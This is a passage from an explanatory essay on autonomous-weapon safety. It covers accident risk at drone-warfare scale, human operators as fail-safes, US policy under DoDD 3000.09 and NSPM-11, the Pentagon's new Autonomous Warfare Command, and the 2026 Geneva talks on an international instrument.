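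The argument that accidents are inevitable does little to establish how often they will happen, and an autonomous weapon with rare accidents might still kill fewer civilians than soldiers would. But even rare accidents could add up at the scale of current drone warfare. According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, Ukraine uses hundreds of thousands of drones every month. If 200,000 autonomous drones flew each month and one flight in 100,000 ended in a serious accident, there would be two such accidents a month on average.

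Perrow's critics point to organisations that run dangerous technology for years with few serious accidents. In the 1980s researchers from the University of California, Berkeley, studied American aircraft carriers, where aircraft land within metres of fuel and bombs. They attributed the good safety record to constant training, overlapping checks and a rule that even the lowest-ranking sailors on deck must halt flying if they see a danger. US Navy submarines are another example. The Navy lost 16 to non-combat causes between 1915 and 1963, then introduced a strict programme for certifying parts and repairs. It has not lost a certified submarine since.

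These organisations differ from an army that uses cheap drones. A carrier's crew repeats the same operations thousands of times and can question everyone involved after a mistake, whereas a loitering munition usually destroys the evidence. The Navy can also spend years certifying a submarine because it expects to keep it for decades. If a drone costs $500 and a better fuse, a second sensor and a separate monitor add $200, the same budget buys 29% fewer drones. An army short of drones at the front may well prefer the cheaper version, especially if the safeguards mostly protect people on the other side.

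Limiting autonomous weapons to narrow uses is a better answer to Perrow's argument. A ship's automatic gun that fires only at fast objects approaching over open sea has fewer chances to hit a civilian than a drone searching a town. Such guns can still hit the wrong target. During an exercise in 1996, a Japanese destroyer's automatic gun shot down the American aircraft that was towing its practice target. The two crew members ejected safely. Investigators concluded that an officer had ordered the gun to fire while the aircraft was still in range.

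Scharre himself thinks the risks of very simple autonomous weapons may be manageable in limited, controlled settings. The remaining disagreement is largely about whether armies will keep to such settings during a war. They might not, because drones with a narrow target list waste flights when they find nothing on it, and an enemy will learn to avoid using whatever is listed. Someone can also switch the software from attacking tanks in an empty valley to attacking trucks near a village by editing a few lines of the mission file.

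American counter-drone policy shows how urgency can change safety rules. In September 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using a counter-drone weapon. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, the services may not repeat a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates new risk. Officials must also grant interim approval when tests indicate low or manageable risk. There is a good case for this, because enemy drones can kill soldiers while a weapon awaits approval. The memo doesn't cover attack drones, but anyone who wants to field those sooner could make the same argument.

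Perrow's followers are probably right that large numbers of cheap, linked autonomous drones would have serious accidents in a long war. Their case is much weaker for a single-use drone that hunts tanks for 30 minutes in an area without civilians, because such a drone isn't especially complex and its worst failure is one explosion.

### When a person can act as the fail-safe

Scharre argues that a weapon has a natural fail-safe if a person must approve each attack, because the operator can stop it after the first sign of trouble. In September 1983 a Soviet officer, Stanislav Petrov, received a satellite warning that the United States had launched five nuclear missiles. He reported it as a false alarm, partly because he thought a real attack would involve far more missiles. Sunlight on clouds had caused the warning. Petrov succeeded because he had several minutes to think and could use knowledge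 that was not built into the warning system.

An operator approving drone strikes may lack both the time and the independent information needed to catch an error. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute, and almost everything they knew came from the system that had mislabelled the aircraft. An operator who sees only a box marked "armoured vehicle" and a score depends on the system in the same way, and may also be prone to automation bias. A clear picture of the whole street would help more than a larger box or a more precise score.

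An operator who supervises many drones has less time to review each request to attack. Suppose each drone sends a request every five minutes and the operator needs 20 seconds to study the image. Ten drones would take up 40 seconds of every minute. Twenty would require 80 seconds of review per minute, so requests would pile up until the operator rushed, the requests timed out, or someone set the drones to attack without approval.

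UNIDIR doubts that combining people and machines is enough to prevent accidents. It notes that aerospace research shows more automation can increase a user's mental workload. A person who has spent an hour watching software work normally may struggle to understand what it is doing when something suddenly goes wrong. Scharre is more hopeful about human-machine teams and prefers them whenever possible, but he agrees that they can't eliminate the risk.

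A person is therefore most useful before a drone dives, when there is still time to study the picture. People can also act as a fail-safe between launches by checking the results of one group of drones before sending the next. They don't need a radio link to the drones for this, but they need some way to see what the drones hit.

### What American policy requires

The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) requires testing to provide "sufficient confidence" that a weapon will finish its attacks within the time, area and other limits that its commander and operator intended. If the weapon can't, it must end the engagement or get further input from an operator. A drone without a radio link can only end the engagement. The directive also requires designs that minimise the probability and consequences of failures, displays that trained operators can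 readily understand, and clear procedures for switching functions off.

The directive requires a weapon to end an engagement but doesn't specify what an aircraft should do next. It also sets no maximum failure rate, and instead assigns a senior official to oversee work on minimum thresholds for risk and reliability.

Most new autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before use. An approved weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, targets, surroundings or expected enemy countermeasures change substantially. If applied strictly, this rule might require a review every time developers retrain a drone's detector for a new front. Last-mile autonomy is exempt, as are some supervised weapons that defend bases, ships and vehicles against objects. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the senior review, though not the legal one,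 in cases of urgent military need, when the pressure to hurry is greatest.

President Trump ordered an update in June 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the defence secretary 90 days, until 3 September, to issue a new version and required a review every year. Tan described the update as pending in late July. No new version appears to have been made public by early December, but one may exist, since the Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine in April without disclosing it publicly.

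The memorandum calls for faster adoption of AI and fewer barriers, but also for systems that are reliable, robust and controllable. It defines a controllable system as one that people can monitor and, when necessary, correct. Read strictly, this definition excludes a drone that nobody can contact in flight. A looser reading would include it if people could correct later drones. The memorandum also requires that companies be unable to disable military AI systems without the government's approval, so a manufacturer that found a dangerous fault could not switch off the affected drones on its own.

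The revised targeting doctrine goes further towards autonomy. According to NDTV, it says the speed of future wars "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". The doctrine also warns that automation does not replace human thinking, and a Pentagon official said a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. Anthropic, which supplies AI tools to the Pentagon's classified networks, fell out with the department after insisting that the technology was not yet reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons.

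CSIS wants the updated directive to cover software that assigns targets to many drones, as well as the drones. This would be sensible for safety, because an error in a central program could reach every drone on the network, whatever safeguards each one has. CSIS also argues that "indefinite caution is not a neutral posture", because Russia is learning from combat while the United States deliberates. It recommends gaining experience in training exercises, where a failure is less likely to kill civilians.

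The Pentagon is reorganising to field autonomous weapons faster. In September 2026 Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command as part of a shift towards cheaper systems (The Straits Times, *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*). Vincent (2026) reported that officials want the command to begin operating by 1 October 2027 (*Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). The Army has orders to speed up the fielding of "autonomous fires", which covers artillery and other long-range weapons, by the 2028 fiscal year, according to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*.

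### The ICRC's proposal and the Geneva talks

The ICRC wants a treaty that would ban unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people directly, and restrict the rest. In its 2021 position, a weapon is unpredictable if nobody can sufficiently understand, predict and explain its effects. The proposed restrictions resemble the safeguards described above. They would limit the types of target, the area and duration of use, and use near civilians, and would require human supervision and the ability to switch the weapon off.

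Whether a drone's behaviour is "sufficiently" predictable depends on how and where it is used. A commander might predict quite well what a drone will do if it hunts tanks for half an hour in an empty valley, but have little idea what the same drone would do over a town in snow. The ban would therefore have to cover how a weapon is used as well as its design. Inspectors could examine the design before anyone used the weapon, but they would rarely see the mission file for a particular flight.

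States discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which also contains the landmine rules on self-destruction. Anews, a Turkish news site, reported that they agreed at the convention's review conference in November 2026 to spend two years developing an international instrument. They did not agree to negotiate a binding treaty, but the group of government experts developing the instrument will recommend whether it should be binding.

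Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the agreement a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty was still possible. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity, noting that 163 states had supported negotiations in a UN General Assembly committee the month before. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a binding instrument finished by the end of 2026. The experts' two-year period will end in late 2028, about a year after the new American command is due to start operating.
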